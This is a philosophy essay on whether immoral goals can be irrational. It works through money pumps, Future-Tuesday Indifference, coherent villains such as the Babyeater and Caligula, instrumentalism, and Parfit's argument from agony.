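Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, explains what can happen to someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If he starts with A, he should be willing to trade it for C, and then to trade C for B. He will then pay a small sum to get from B back to A, and so he ends up with what he had at the start, minus the money. Nobody has to exploit him for the fault to show. If we put all three in front of him and let him take one, then whichever he takes, he would rather have had one of the others. (Broome argues that even the rule against circles needs judgements about which differences between outcomes matter, but let us grant for now that it does not.)

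Future-Tuesday Indifference can look like another example of this, at least if the man's preferences flip at midnight. Suppose he is due to suffer 10 units of pain on Wednesday, and he would pay a dollar to avoid each unit of pain he cares about. On Monday, somebody offers to replace the Wednesday pain with 90 units on Tuesday, for a dollar. He doesn't care about future Tuesday pain, so to him this is like losing $1 rather than $10, and he pays. At midnight he starts to care about Tuesday's pain. He can return to 10 units on Wednesday for another dollar, which to him is like losing $11 rather than $90, so he pays again. He now faces the same pain as at the start and has lost two dollars.

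But his preferences are not circular, because he ranks the outcomes in one consistent order on Monday and in another on Tuesday. A commenter in *John Danaher on the Superintelligent Will*, an online discussion, says the problem is the change from one day to the next. The commenter adds that the man may never see any point in curing himself, because on other days learning to care about Tuesdays does not look like an improvement to him, and by Tuesday it is too late.

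The man can avoid paying to end up where he started if he foresees that his preference will reverse. On Monday, he should realize that if he accepts the first swap, he will accept the second as well. He would then face 10 units on Wednesday and lose two dollars, which is as bad to him as 12 units. Refusing leaves him with only the 10 units, so he refuses. Alternatively, he could make the first swap irreversible, perhaps by paying the hospital to ignore anything he says on Tuesday. On Monday, this seems worthwhile to him as long as the swap and the precaution together cost less than ten dollars. On Tuesday, he will suffer all 90 units and be unable to switch back, though he would pay up to eighty dollars to do so.

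The loss therefore came from poor planning. A man who sells his winter coat cheaply every July and buys it back at full price every November is wasting money, but there is nothing wrong with wanting a coat only in winter.

*On Whether to Prefer Pain to Pass* (Dougherty 2011) describes a similar trap for ordinary people. Like the patient in Parfit's hospital, most of us would rather have a pain behind us than ahead of us. Dougherty argues that if we are also averse to risk, we will take a series of pills to insure ourselves against misfortune, and the pills will leave us with more pain and no better off in any respect. At most, this shows that something is wrong with holding both attitudes together. According to a later discussion in *Can We Turn People Into Pain Pumps?*, Dougherty takes the argument to count against the preference for past pain. Someone who thought that preference reasonable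 could blame the aversion to risk instead.

### The same indifference without the flip

Now suppose the man gives Tuesday pain zero weight no matter what day it is. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* calls such an agent "tenselessly" indifferent. To compare two outcomes, he adds up his pains on every day except Tuesdays, adds a unit for each dollar he spends, and prefers the outcome with the lower total. His preferences are complete because, for any two totals, either one is lower or they are equal. They are also transitive because if one total is lower than a second, and the second is lower than a third, the first is lower than the third.

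If someone offers him the same two swaps, he takes the first and refuses the second. The table gives the cost of each choice as each man sees it at the time, leaving out money he has already spent.

| Choice | Man whose preferences flip | Man with a fixed weight of zero |
|---|---|---|
| Monday: keep 10 units on Wednesday | 10 | 10 |
| Monday: pay $1 for 90 units on Tuesday instead | 1 | 1 |
| Tuesday: keep 90 units today | 90 | 0 |
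| Tuesday: pay $1 to go back to 10 units on Wednesday | 11 | 11 |
| Result | 10 units of pain, $2 poorer | 90 units of pain, $1 poorer |

No other series of swaps could leave him with his original pains and less money either. He accepts a swap only if it lowers his total, so his total must be lower after any series of swaps than before it. Having the same pains and less money would make his total higher.

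He counts this as a profit of nine, but anyone else would say he has paid a dollar to make his pain nine times worse. He has done much worse than the man who wasted two dollars, yet only the other man's preferences were in conflict. If something is wrong with the man who never changes his mind, we can't find it by looking for conflicting preferences. We have to say that he gives Tuesday pain the wrong weight.

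### The Babyeater and Caligula

The coherent Babyeater passes the same tests. Suppose he gives an outcome 100 points for each baby eaten and 1 point for each clear night he can spend on astronomy, and prefers whichever outcome has more points. He prefers three babies and 20 clear nights, worth 320 points, to two babies and 50 clear nights, worth 250. His preferences are complete and transitive for the same reason as before. When he is unsure what will happen, he multiplies the points by the probabilities, so he prefers three babies for certain to an even chance of five or none. If his points never change, nobody can take his money by leading him through a series of trades that leaves him with what he started with, minus the money.

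His beliefs and intentions need not conflict either. His factual beliefs are true, so they cannot contradict one another, and he intends whatever means he thinks necessary. He would be incoherent if he believed that he ought to stop but carried on. But he may believe that eating children is good, and he could keep that belief while meeting every requirement on the list.

Asking the Babyeater how he would have liked it if adults had eaten him may not reveal any incoherence in his goal. In *Immorality and Irrationality*, Worsnip mentions a version of the Golden Rule that forbids a person to intend to do something to someone else while wanting her not to do it to him in similar circumstances. Worsnip points out that we can accept this as a moral rule and still deny that breaking it is incoherent. The Babyeater also need not break it, because he may sincerely think that his parents would have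 done well to eat him.

In *Morality as consistency in living* (1999), the philosopher Allan Gibbard discusses an ideally coherent Caligula, named after the Roman emperor notorious for his cruelty. We can imagine that this Caligula wants other people's suffering for its own sake, and that all his beliefs, preferences and plans fit together. Anyone who thinks that coherence rules out gross immorality has to find a conflict in his mind.

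A murderer may even violate the ordinary requirements of coherence by being too gentle. In Worsnip's example, Villanelle intends to kill Eve in the most violent way possible and believes that this means using a cleaver. If she does not intend to use a cleaver, her attitudes are incoherent. She could also resolve this by deciding not to kill Eve, but the requirement does not favour that solution.

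### Asking for unity as well as consistency

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith argued that a set of desires, like a set of beliefs, becomes more rational as it becomes more coherent and unified. A theory of gravity is better for covering falling apples, the tides and the planets with one law. Similarly, a woman may want each of her friends to do well and later come to want people in general to do well. The general desire helps to explain and justify the particular ones, which were previously unconnected. Smith hoped that if everyone improved their desires in this way, with full information, they would end up wanting the same things.

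Chappell used this idea in 2007 against arbitrary exceptions. A man who cares about every day except Tuesday has a general concern with one exception, and his desires would be more unified without it. The same goes for an altruist whose concern stops a mile from his house. Chappell had made a more ambitious version of the argument in *Why be moral?* (2005), which discusses the amoralist, who knows what morality demands but asks why he should care. Chappell argued that self-interest would lead such a person to value at least a few other people for their own sake, since he needs friends. But valuing only those few would be arbitrary. A general desire for human well-being would unify his concern for himself and his friends, so even the amoralist has reason to care about morality.

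The result of this test depends largely on the desires the agent starts with. The amoralist already cares about his friends and can extend that concern to other people. Caligula may have no friends he cares about in this way. If he is cruel to everyone except his sister, he could make his desires more unified by being cruel to her too. The coherent Babyeater has no exception to remove. Even the man who ignores pain on Tuesdays could remove his exception by ignoring it on the other six days too.

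One of Chappell's readers objected that the demand for unity has no natural stopping point. If it is more coherent to care about happiness on every day of the week than on only six, it should be more coherent still to care about everyone's happiness than only one's own. We could then include every organism, then every emotion, and eventually every property of every object. Each step removes a distinction that looks arbitrary from the next. The simplest preference of all gives every possible world the same score, so the demand for unity, pushed far enough, leads to indifference between all outcomes.

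Chappell replied that only some distinctions matter, and that preferring happy states to miserable ones is not objectionably arbitrary. If there are any normative reasons at all, he wrote, they surely include reasons to prefer happiness to misery, and it is very doubtful that they include reasons to prefer pain on Tuesdays to pain on other days. His reader would not grant special authority to any preference, and suggested that humans find the preference for happiness compelling only because of how they evolved.

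Chappell's reply seems right, but it changes the argument. The demand for unity was supposed to explain what is wrong with ignoring Tuesdays, but now we have to know that the day of the week doesn't matter, and that misery does, before we can tell which exceptions to remove. The comparison with physics has the same weakness. The simplest theory of the world might be that nothing exists, and physicists don't adopt it because the evidence rules it out. If desires have anything like evidence, it is presumably the reasons for and against them, and then those reasons, more than the demand for unity, explain what is wrong with a desire. The agent's existing desires could serve as the evidence instead, but Caligula's existing desires support cruelty.

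Smith has also given up this part of his theory. In *Rethinking The Moral Problem* (2024), he says that *The Moral Problem* gave the wrong account of what makes desires open to criticism, and that a more promising one comes from thinking about what agents are.

### From valuing anything to valuing everyone

Immanuel Kant held that immoral action is contrary to reason, and some of his modern followers take this to mean that immoral people are incoherent. *The Sources of Normativity* (Korsgaard 1992) gives the best-known argument of this kind. Very roughly, the argument is that human beings can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it. When someone acts on it, he treats his endorsement as enough to make the goal worth pursuing. He is therefore committed to valuing himself as a creature who can set goals, which Kantians call valuing his humanity. Other people have humanity too, so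 he must value it in them. If this argument works, Caligula cannot value anything, including cruelty, without being committed to valuing the people he torments.

Worsnip criticises a more explicit version of the argument from Julia Markovits's book *Moral Reason* (2014), and he thinks his objections also apply to Korsgaard. Markovits's example begins with someone who values flossing his teeth. She argues that, to be coherent, he must also value healthy teeth, which in turn commits him to valuing the avoidance of pain (or a longer life), then himself, and finally humanity. Every step relies on the principle that someone who values a means must also value the more fundamental end it serves.

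Worsnip replies that a combination of attitudes can be bad without being incoherent. Suppose a man has good reason to propose to his girlfriend tonight, and equally good reason to watch a gory horror film with her tonight. Either plan would be fine, but doing both would be a terrible idea. If he thinks doing both would be wonderful, he is mistaken, but his plans do not conflict. Worsnip proposes a test to separate the two kinds of fault. If attitudes are incoherent, we should be able to see this without judging what would be a good reason for having any of them.

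Valuing flossing but not healthy teeth seems odd because we assume that healthy teeth are the only good reason to floss. A man who flossed for its own sake would be mistaken about what is worth doing, but his attitudes would not conflict. He would be incoherent if he valued flossing as a means to healthy teeth but did not value healthy teeth. Avoiding this incoherence, however, only requires people to value whatever they are aiming at, which for Caligula is other people's pain.

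Korsgaard has a better reply to this than Markovits, because her argument is not about which further end makes flossing worthwhile. She could say that anyone who acts on reflection must regard his own choice as the source of his goal's value, whatever the goal is, and that this is a fact about him and not a judgement of ours. But the coherent Babyeater does not seem to regard his choice that way. He thinks that eating children is good and that he chose it for that reason. If we think he is wrong, we are disagreeing with him about where value comes from, not pointing out a conflict in his mind. Even if he did value his own humanity, consistency would only require him to admit that other people's humanity matters to them, which he could do without caring about it himself.

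Korsgaard answers this last point by arguing that reasons are public, much as the meanings of words are. When a victim begs her tormentor to stop, he cannot hear her words as mere noise, and Korsgaard thinks he already acknowledges a reason by understanding them. The Babyeaters' children can talk, so the adults constantly hear such pleas. But someone can understand that another person is asking him to stop, and even why, without taking it as a reason to stop, as Caligula does when he understands his victims perfectly well and enjoys it.

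A Kantian might also say that Worsnip's idea of incoherence is too narrow. Kiesewetter offers a wider one, treating incoherence as a sure sign that someone has failed to respond to her reasons. As Worsnip explains, by this standard a single attitude is also incoherent if no possible evidence could give someone sufficient reason for it. Kiesewetter's example is Future-Tuesday Indifference. He did not mean to include immoral intentions, but Worsnip thinks an intention to torture babies for fun would probably qualify. The Babyeater's end looks like an even better candidate. Eating a baby might prevent a catastrophe in some strange circumstances, but that would give him reason to want it as a means, and he wants it for its own sake.

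This wider standard condemns the Babyeater's goal by itself, but only for someone who already accepts that nothing could make baby-eating worth wanting for its own sake, and the Babyeater doesn't accept that. Worsnip makes a related point about Markovits, who hoped that coherence would be a fixed point for settling disputes about reasons. It can't be if people have to settle the dispute before they can tell who is coherent. A less ambitious Kantian could accept this and simply hold that some goals are never reasonable, a position close to Chappell's.

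### Smith's argument from agency

Smith's later argument, in *Are There Reasons to Act Morally?*, a lecture he gave in China in 2018, starts from what a rational agent is rather than from judgements about reasons. For Smith, a rational agent is someone who can find out what the world is like and act to get what he wants. An ideal agent could do both whatever the world was like and whatever he wanted, so his success would never depend on luck. Worsnip does not discuss this argument.

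Some desires would make this impossible. Suppose an agent wants, for its own sake, to believe that grass is red. Since grass is green, he must either fail to get what he wants or fail to know the colour of grass. Smith infers that an ideal agent would also have a stronger desire not to interfere with his ability to know things. By similar reasoning, he would want to maintain his abilities and not sabotage his future projects.

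So far, these desires concern only the agent himself. But Smith points out that we are at the mercy of other people in much the same way as our future selves are at the mercy of our present selves. If a man's neighbours leave him alone but have no settled desire to do so, he is only lucky. He would be more secure if they were ideal agents who wanted to help everyone, or at least knew that ideal agents would want this and had the self-control to act accordingly. Smith concludes that ideal agents would have strong desires to help all agents develop and use their abilities, and not to interfere with them. Since he holds that only ideal agents escape all criticism from the standpoint of reason, everyone has reason not to harm others.

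If Smith's argument worked, it would condemn both Caligula and the Babyeater, since the Babyeaters' children have full-sized brains and can reason, and being eaten destroys those abilities. Worsnip's test does not obviously rule the argument out, because Smith's premises are about what makes someone good at being an agent, not about which goals are good. One might ask why the Babyeater should want to be a better agent, when most people would not mind learning that they would make bad burglars. Smith can answer that being an agent, unlike burglary, is not something people can give up, at least while they still want anything.

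Smith's argument is weakest where it moves from oneself to other people. He shows that an agent's abilities are more secure when other people want to help him, but it doesn't follow that they are more secure when he wants to help other people. To close the gap, Smith supposes that an ideal agent lives among other agents who are ideal in the same way. But we can only be sure that these neighbours would help him if we already know that ideal agents care about others, which is what the argument was meant to prove.

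The Babyeaters illustrate both points. Only one child in a hundred survives, so every adult has been extraordinarily lucky to grow up able to think and act. Smith could fairly say that abilities that depend on such luck are far from secure. But an adult Babyeater who accepted this would have reason to wish that his own parents had been merciful. He could wish that and still want to eat his children, who are too small to stop him.

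## Whether means-end reasoning can stand alone

If the Babyeater passes every test of coherence, someone might conclude that there is nothing left to criticise. On this view, called instrumentalism, people are irrational when they fail to take the means to their ends or when their attitudes conflict, but no end is unreasonable in itself. Instrumentalism is often attributed to Hume, although he criticised only false judgements. An example of Broome's, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) retells, suggests that Hume's standard was too narrow. A man knows that his hotel is on fire and that he can escape only through the window. He intends to live, but he sits on the windowsill singing happily until the flames reach him. An instrumentalist can criticise him for not taking the means to his end, but Hume can't, because the man has no false beliefs.

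If the only truth about reasons were that a reason for an end is also a reason for the means, nobody would have any reasons, because there would be no reasons for ends in the first place. Most instrumentalists therefore add that reasons start with a person's desires. Their critics argue that this position is unstable, and that anyone who goes this far beyond Hume must either go further or return to his view.

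### A norm that no desire supplies

An instrumentalist might say that nothing can require the Babyeater to care about children, because a requirement applies to someone only through his desires. Finlay's *Against All Reason?* sets out an objection from Christine Korsgaard and Jean Hampton, who ask where the requirement to take the means to one's ends comes from. Perhaps evolution has given everyone a general desire to take those means. But people might have lacked that desire, and the man on the windowsill would be irrational even without it, so the requirement doesn't come from a desire. The instrumentalist must therefore either reject this requirement too or stop dismissing Kant's moral law merely because no desire supplies it.

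Giving the man another desire would not help, and a dialogue Lewis Carroll published in 1895 shows why. His Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing, but not that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles gets him to grant a further premise: if the first two premises are true, so is the conclusion. The Tortoise still won't draw the conclusion, and he could go on granting such premises forever without drawing it. Similarly, if the man on the windowsill were given the further end of taking the means to his ends, he wouldn't act on it, because he doesn't act on the ends he already has.

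Finlay responds by going back to Hume. He denies that reason commands anyone to take the means to their ends, and calls the norm "a mere phantasm of our confusion". He says a genuine command of reason must be one that people could break and that it is evidently reasonable to expect them to keep. He then tests several wordings of the norm. He rejects "If something is a means to what you want, do it" because it would require people to take every possible means, including those they have never heard of. Suppose the norm required only that people try to take a means they believe necessary. A man who wants to give his wife a sapphire ring, and could only get one by stealing it, would then have to try to steal it. The sensible thing is to give up the plan, so the norm must also allow people to give up their ends. Even this version requires too much if an end is just something a person wants, because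 someone who thinks world peace could be achieved only by slaughtering half the world's population need not stop valuing peace.

An end therefore has to be something a person wills, which takes more commitment than wanting it. But Finlay argues that if willing is strong enough to make the norm reasonable, nobody can break the norm, because a person who won't take the means he thinks necessary does not will the end. This is often true. A man who has "intended" to write a novel for twenty years without writing a word probably only wishes he had written one. The argument is less convincing for the man on the windowsill, or for the people Korsgaard describes whose rage or depression keeps them from doing what they know they must. Even if Finlay is right, his reply can't save instrumentalism, because he avoids the charge of inconsistency by giving up the instrumental norm. On his view, neither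 the man on the windowsill nor the Babyeater violates any requirement of reason.

Donald Hubin keeps the norm. In *Irrational Desires* (1991), he describes an agent who cares only about maximising his winnings and knows that the events he is betting on are independent, but bets as if earlier results affected later ones. His betting is irrational even though his beliefs are in order. Hubin concludes that "a thing need not be representational to be contrary to reason", which removes Hume's main argument for exempting desires. He still exempts them, at least when they do not rest on other desires. We can criticise such a desire for its effects, as when a passion for late-night television keeps someone from things that matter more to her, but not for its object. In "The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality" (2001), Hubin accepts that the norm has no further ground. Carroll's dialogue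 suggests that this is less evasive than it may sound, since logic is in a similar position, where adding premises cannot justify the step from premises to conclusion.

If Hubin can have one norm without a ground, a Kantian will ask why she can't have two. Sobel (2005), in *Instrumental Rationality*, suggests a difference. He compares failing to pursue one's own ends to giving an invalid argument, and pursuing something worthless to arguing from a false premise. Experts agree more often on whether an argument is valid than on whether its premises are true. Likewise, people who disagree about what is worth pursuing can often agree on what to do if a given thing is worth pursuing. This is a good reason to be more confident of the instrumental norm than of any list of worthwhile ends, but it is no reason to think that no end is worthless, just as disagreement about premises doesn't show that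 no premise is false.

Others hold that following the norm is part of having ends. If a man would do nothing to stay alive, whatever the danger, we would doubt that staying alive was one of his ends. This would give instrumentalists the difference they need, because nobody can have ends while ignoring means altogether, but the Babyeater clearly has ends while ignoring what happens to children. Peter Railton adds that someone who asks why he should bother with practical reason is already asking whether it would serve his ends. James Dreier goes further and concludes that all ultimate reasons are instrumental. He argues that nobody could give reasons for action to a person who refused to move from ends to means, just as Achilles can't give the Tortoise a reason to believe anything by argument.

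The conclusion does not follow, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. A person may need a certain ability to respond to reasons, but that doesn't determine what the reasons are. The account also does not explain what is wrong with an occasional lapse. Korsgaard, who defends a Kantian version, says that someone who always let idleness or timidity divert him would never really will anything. But a man who lapses once still has ends and is still an agent. If we make the connection between ends and means so tight that no lapse is possible, we return to Finlay's view that there is no norm to break. Korsgaard also says that willing an end commits a person to the means, so that anyone who lapses breaks his own commitment. This explains what is wrong with a single lapse only if people prescribe their ends to themselves, but someone can pursue an end that he sees nothing good in.

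Hubin's position seems the most stable of the three, but it rules out one objection to a requirement to care about others. Someone who already accepts a norm that no desire supplies can't object to that requirement merely because no desire supplies it.

### Maurice's holidays

Broome attacks the other half of instrumentalism, the demand for consistency. In his terms, a moderate Humean thinks any preference is rational as long as it is consistent with the person's other preferences, while an extreme Humean thinks any pattern of preferences is rational. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome argues that moderates must either become extreme or stop being Humeans. He questions a point we granted earlier, that the rule against circular preferences is neutral about what is worth preferring.

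Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, reconstructs the argument. Maurice prefers mountaineering to staying at home, staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering. His preferences go round in a circle, but Maurice has an explanation. If he stayed at home when he could have gone mountaineering, he would look like a coward. If he stayed at home when the alternative was Rome, he would not. He also enjoys looking cultured when he turns down the mountains for Rome. Staying at home is therefore two different outcomes as far as he is concerned, and he ranks the outcomes like this, from best to worst:

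1. staying at home when he could have gone to Rome
2. visiting Rome
3. mountaineering
4. staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering

All three of his original preferences agree with this list, and the circle has gone.

We can't simply forbid people to redescribe their options, because redescribing them is sometimes right. In an example from Amartya Sen, a guest chooses between two desserts, and his host eats the other. The guest takes a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple. But when offered the two apples, he politely takes the small one. His choices look circular only if we describe his options without including what his host gets.

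But anyone can redescribe the options in this way to remove any circle of preferences. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If we describe each option by what she could have had instead, "A when she could have had B" is a different outcome from "A when she could have had C". The three options become six outcomes, and each of her three choices is between two outcomes that appear in no other choice. Transitivity applies only when two preferences have an outcome in common, so it never applies to her choices. Even someone who trades A for C, then C for B, and then pays to get A back can say that he has not ended up where he started, because having A after giving up B is a new outcome that he thinks is worth the money.

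Broome thinks the rule against circular preferences has content only if we limit how outcomes can be redescribed. We could treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Or we could let people draw whatever distinctions they like, but require them to be indifferent between outcomes that don't differ in such a way. Suppose that looking like a coward is too trivial to justify a preference. Then either Maurice's two ways of staying at home are one outcome, and his preferences are circular, or they are two outcomes, and it is irrational for him to prefer one to the other. A moderate Humean can't say this, because she allows people to prefer anything to anything if the preference fits with their others. Without some such limit, her rule against circular preferences permits every pattern of choice.

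Dreier replied in 1996 that Maurice's own concerns can settle which differences count. We should ask whether he cares what he is turning down. His preferences are irrational if he had not noticed that they form a circle, or if he had noticed but does not care about the alternatives. Dreier also suggests asking Maurice about a choice he could never face in practice, between staying at home when he could have gone to Rome and going mountaineering. If he would rather stay at home, as the list above implies, his preferences are acceptable.

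Mamou also defends the moderate Humean, but thinks this test gives the wrong answers. He imagines Mauricette, who makes the same three choices as Maurice for different reasons. She chooses the mountains over home because she loves skiing, and Rome over the mountains because she loves the city. But she chooses home over Rome, because being in Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. As far as we know, she prefers skiing to staying at home whatever else is available, so she fails the test, although her preferences seem no less reasonable than Maurice's. Mamou argues instead that decision theory assumes the description of a choice includes everything relevant to the person choosing, and that we need a separate theory to judge whether a description is good.

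This seems to partly rescue the moderate Humean. She can say that transitivity applies to outcomes as the agent himself distinguishes them. The rule would be empty if Maurice's choices were the only evidence of what he cares about, but there is other evidence, such as how he feels when his friends call him timid. If he feels nothing, we can tell him that his excuse is false. She does have to admit that, for any pattern of choices, some possible person who minded the right things could make those choices without being irrational. Broome would call this collapse, but it does not imply that Maurice himself can rationally choose in a circle if he has no such concerns.

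### The killer and the cleaver

If adopting an end gave a person a reason to take the means to it, Worsnip's Villanelle, who intends to kill Eve and thinks she needs a cleaver to do it, could create a reason to use one just by making up her mind. In *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, Raz (2005) denies that a would-be murderer can create reasons in this way. In his view, having the end of killing an innocent person gives someone no reason to buy poison, not even a small one that other reasons outweigh.

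Even so, Villanelle is incoherent if she keeps to her plan but refuses to pick up a cleaver. Thomas Hill (1973) and Stephen Darwall (1983) were among the first to suggest how both things could be true. Compare two requirements:

- If you intend an end and believe that some means is necessary, then you ought to intend the means.
- You ought not to combine intending an end, believing that some means is necessary, and not intending the means.

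Villanelle has the intention and the belief, so the first version implies that she ought to intend to use a cleaver. The second does not, since she can also comply by giving up the murder. Philosophers call the second version a wide-scope requirement, because the "ought" covers the whole combination.

Raz thinks that this solves only part of the problem. If Villanelle has a reason either to give up the murder or to pick up the cleaver, then picking up the cleaver is one way of doing what she has reason to do, so she seems to have a reason to pick it up. Broome disputes this kind of inference. If you have a reason to avoid being hungry this afternoon, and lunch is on the table, killing yourself would also prevent hunger, but Broome thinks you have no reason at all to do that. In *Instrumental Rationality* (2005), a response to his critics, Raz answers that perhaps you do have such a reason,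 but one so weak that it would be misleading to mention it.

In *Weighting for a Plausible Humean Theory of Reasons*, Schroeder (2007) defends Humeans in a similar way. He argues that the objection that they allow too many reasons depends on assumptions about how much reasons weigh. If the weight of a reason need not match the strength of the desire behind it, Villanelle's reason to use a cleaver could have almost no weight, however badly she wants Eve dead. Raz can hardly object to very weak reasons as such, but he can still say that avoiding hunger is worth something and that killing Eve is not.

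Raz holds that reasons to take means come from the value of what they help to bring about. In his example, Annabel cares about nothing except her career. Feeding her two-year-old child is not one of her ends, but she has a reason to do it, and so a reason to buy food. Villanelle has no reason to buy a cleaver, even though killing Eve is one of her ends. If she fails to buy one, Raz explains any irrationality as a failure to respond properly to what she takes to be reasons. People fail in the same way when they dither about which ends to adopt. He therefore concludes that no special standards apply to reasoning about means, and that instrumental rationality as a distinct kind of rationality is a myth. He also doubts that everyone who neglects a necessary means is irrational. For example, a smoker may intend to quit and believe that he has to stop all at once, but still be working up the nerve.

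In *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, Sylvan argues that even ordinary examples of means-end reasoning are often something else. If you knock on someone's door out of respect for her privacy, the knock is itself a way of respecting her privacy, not a means of bringing about a state of affairs in which people respect it. Sylvan thinks practical reasoning is held together by its connection to what a person values, not by a chain of means and ends. The Babyeaters might accept this, since they could say that they eat their children for the sake of honour and not to produce more of it.

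Sobel doubts Raz's claim that instrumental rationality is a myth. If dithering affects the choice of ends as well as means, we could conclude that instrumental rationality covers more than we thought, rather than that it doesn't exist. Raz calls this playing with words. But Sobel also describes someone who thinks it would be crazy to go to a party, decides to go anyway, and forgets to bring beer. He has made a mistake in carrying out his plan, but since he doesn't think the plan was worthwhile, it is hard to explain the mistake as a poor response to what he thinks valuable. Raz could say that this person must see some attraction in going, just as a person who eats chocolate against his better judgement at least likes the taste. Perhaps people in his position usually do, but forgetting the beer seems to be a mistake either way.

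Sobel's main defence is that desire-based views, on which all of a person's reasons depend on her concerns, are not really Raz's target, because they are about what there is reason to do and not about whether someone is thinking well. They also don't have to say that adopting an end creates a reason. If it did, nobody could adopt an end that she had no reason to pursue. Many defenders of these views avoid this result by basing reasons on what a person would want if she had much better information. Villanelle can't give herself a reason to kill Eve merely by deciding to, because the decision need not affect what she would want if she knew more. But if she would still want Eve dead, the desire-based view implies that she has some reason to kill her, and so some reason to use the cleaver. Sobel has shown that desire-based views need not let people create reasons at will, but he hasn't removed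 the discomfort of saying that Villanelle has a reason to kill Eve.

### From ends in general to a particular end

If all these arguments succeeded despite the replies, instrumentalists would have to accept a norm that doesn't come from any desire, admit that some preferences are irrational in themselves, and stop treating the mere fact that someone has an end as a reason to pursue it. It would then be hard to insist that reason concerns only means, but we still wouldn't know whether wanting babies eaten is contrary to reason.

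Korsgaard and Hampton's argument allows for norms that do not depend on desire, but it does not establish which such norms exist. It would allow for a norm requiring people to avenge every insult just as well as one requiring them to spare children.

Broome's argument comes closer, because he needs to say which differences between outcomes can justify a preference. If a pain's falling on a Tuesday is not such a difference, Parfit's man cannot justify his preference. But the difference between eating a child and letting it live surely can justify a preference, if any difference can. The Babyeater sees this difference as clearly as anyone else does, and prefers that the child be eaten. Neither of Broome's two limits on redescription determines which outcome to prefer.

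Raz says he used murderers only as a vivid illustration. His point is that the fact that someone has a goal is just a fact about him, and is no more a reason to go north than the fact that a tree leans north. This applies to good goals as well as bad ones. A sick woman has reason to take her medicine because of what the illness is doing to her, not because getting well is her goal. Likewise, wanting children eaten gives the Babyeater no reason to eat them, and wanting them spared gives a merciful parent no reason to spare them. If the parent has a reason and the Babyeater does not, her reason must come from facts about the children.

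## Weighing the reasons for and against the goal

The obvious facts to start with are that the children are terrified and that the adults kill them. Chappell assumed that such facts count against wanting babies eaten. His claim needs an argument something like this:

1. Being eaten is terrible for babies.
2. That fact gives anyone a reason not to want babies to be eaten.
3. Nothing about babies being eaten, considered for its own sake, counts in favour of wanting it.
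4. Someone who knows the facts, and wants for its own sake something he has reason only against wanting, is failing to respond to his reasons.
5. So anyone who knows the facts and wants babies eaten for its own sake has a desire that is contrary to reason, in the substantive sense.

Almost nobody denies premise 1. It concerns only how things go for the babies, so a follower of Hume can accept it. It doesn't require a value-based view of what is good or bad for someone. In *Responses*, his replies to critics, Parfit points out that we can believe that a person's life goes well when she gets what she wants, and still believe there are reasons to care about her life whether or not anyone does.

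Desire-based theorists and rational egoists reject premise 2. Desire-based theorists say the babies' terror gives someone a reason only if it connects with what he wants or would want after informed reflection. Rational egoists think each person's reasons come from that person's own interests, so they say the terror gives the Babyeater no reason because he is not the one who suffers. The Babyeater himself is likely to reject premise 3, since he may think eating babies is good. Hume would reject premise 4 because he thinks desires do not respond to reasons at all. Scanlon and Broome could accept all four premises and object only if someone restated the conclusion using the word "irrational".

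### The argument from agony

Parfit's argument from agony, in *Rationality and Reasons*, supports premise 2 with an example of a fact that is meant to give people a reason whether or not they care about it. Suppose a man chooses agony tomorrow to avoid mild pain now. He knows exactly what agony is like, and no amount of reflection would change his mind. According to a desire-based view, he has no reason to choose differently, because the difference between agony and mild pain is not a fact about what he now wants. Parfit thinks this difference obviously gives the man a strong reason to choose differently.

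Chappell takes "agony" to mean an experience that is wholly negative for the person who has it, in order to address the apparent counterexample of masochists. Someone who gets pleasure from a certain amount of pain can weigh the pleasure against the pain. On this argument, there is always a reason against agony, but it can sometimes be worth going through for the sake of something else.

Parfit points out that the views he is criticising appeal only to present desires, including those the person would now have after reflection. On these views, the man has no reason now merely because he will badly want the agony to stop when it comes. Parfit gives the example of a smoker who does not care about her later life and would not care however carefully she thought about it. If she gets lung cancer, she will have many strong desires that the illness will frustrate. Anyone who says that those desires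 give her a reason to stop smoking today implies that she has reason to care about something she doesn't care about. Some defenders of desire-based views try to allow for this by letting future reasons count in the present.

Even if they succeed, they have answered only part of the argument. Nearly everyone wants to avoid agony, so on a desire-based view nearly everyone has a reason to take steps to avoid it. But in his reply to Julia Markovits, Parfit says his main objection is that, on such a view, nobody has a reason to want to avoid it. A woman who has been badly burnt will explain why she never wants to feel like that again by describing what it felt like. Parfit thinks her description justifies her desire. On the view he is attacking, it doesn't, because facts about agony cannot count in favour of wanting to avoid it.

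Hume seems to have found this hard to believe. In a passage Parfit quotes, Hume asks why a man takes exercise. The man wants to stay healthy, because sickness is painful, and he can give no further reason for hating pain. Hume concludes that something must be "desirable on its own account". Parfit says Hume should have written "desired", because calling something desirable means that its features give us reason to want it, and Hume denied that there could be such reasons.

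Markovits suggests that a desire can be justified by how well it fits with a person's other desires. Parfit asks us to compare two explanations of why we have reason to want to avoid future agony. One is that we would intensely dislike the sensations, and the other is that wanting to avoid agony would make our desires more coherent. The first is surely better, and only the first could be used to argue against the Babyeater's goal, because the Babyeater's desires are already coherent.

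The argument from agony relies on a judgement about a case, so it will not convince someone who sincerely thinks that what agony is like has no bearing on whether to want it. But few people think this about their own agony. If the rest are right, a fact can count against wanting something even for a person who does not care about that fact, so his indifference is not enough to show that premise 2 is false. This leaves open whether the suffering of other people is that sort of fact.

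### Why an egoist stops at his own pain

A rational egoist agrees with Parfit that the man who chooses agony tomorrow is being unreasonable. But the egoist says the babies' agony gives the Babyeater no reason for concern, because the Babyeater will not feel it.

Parfit gives a simple counterexample to egoism, which Chappell repeats. A man chooses a painful death because it will save several other people. He knows the facts, is thinking clearly, and most wants to do this. If he let the others die, he would feel no remorse and the rest of his life would be well worth living. The egoist has to say that the man is acting irrationally, which is very hard to believe. The example shows that people can reasonably care about others, but it does not establish premise 2, because someone could accept this and still think that people who don't care are just as reasonable.

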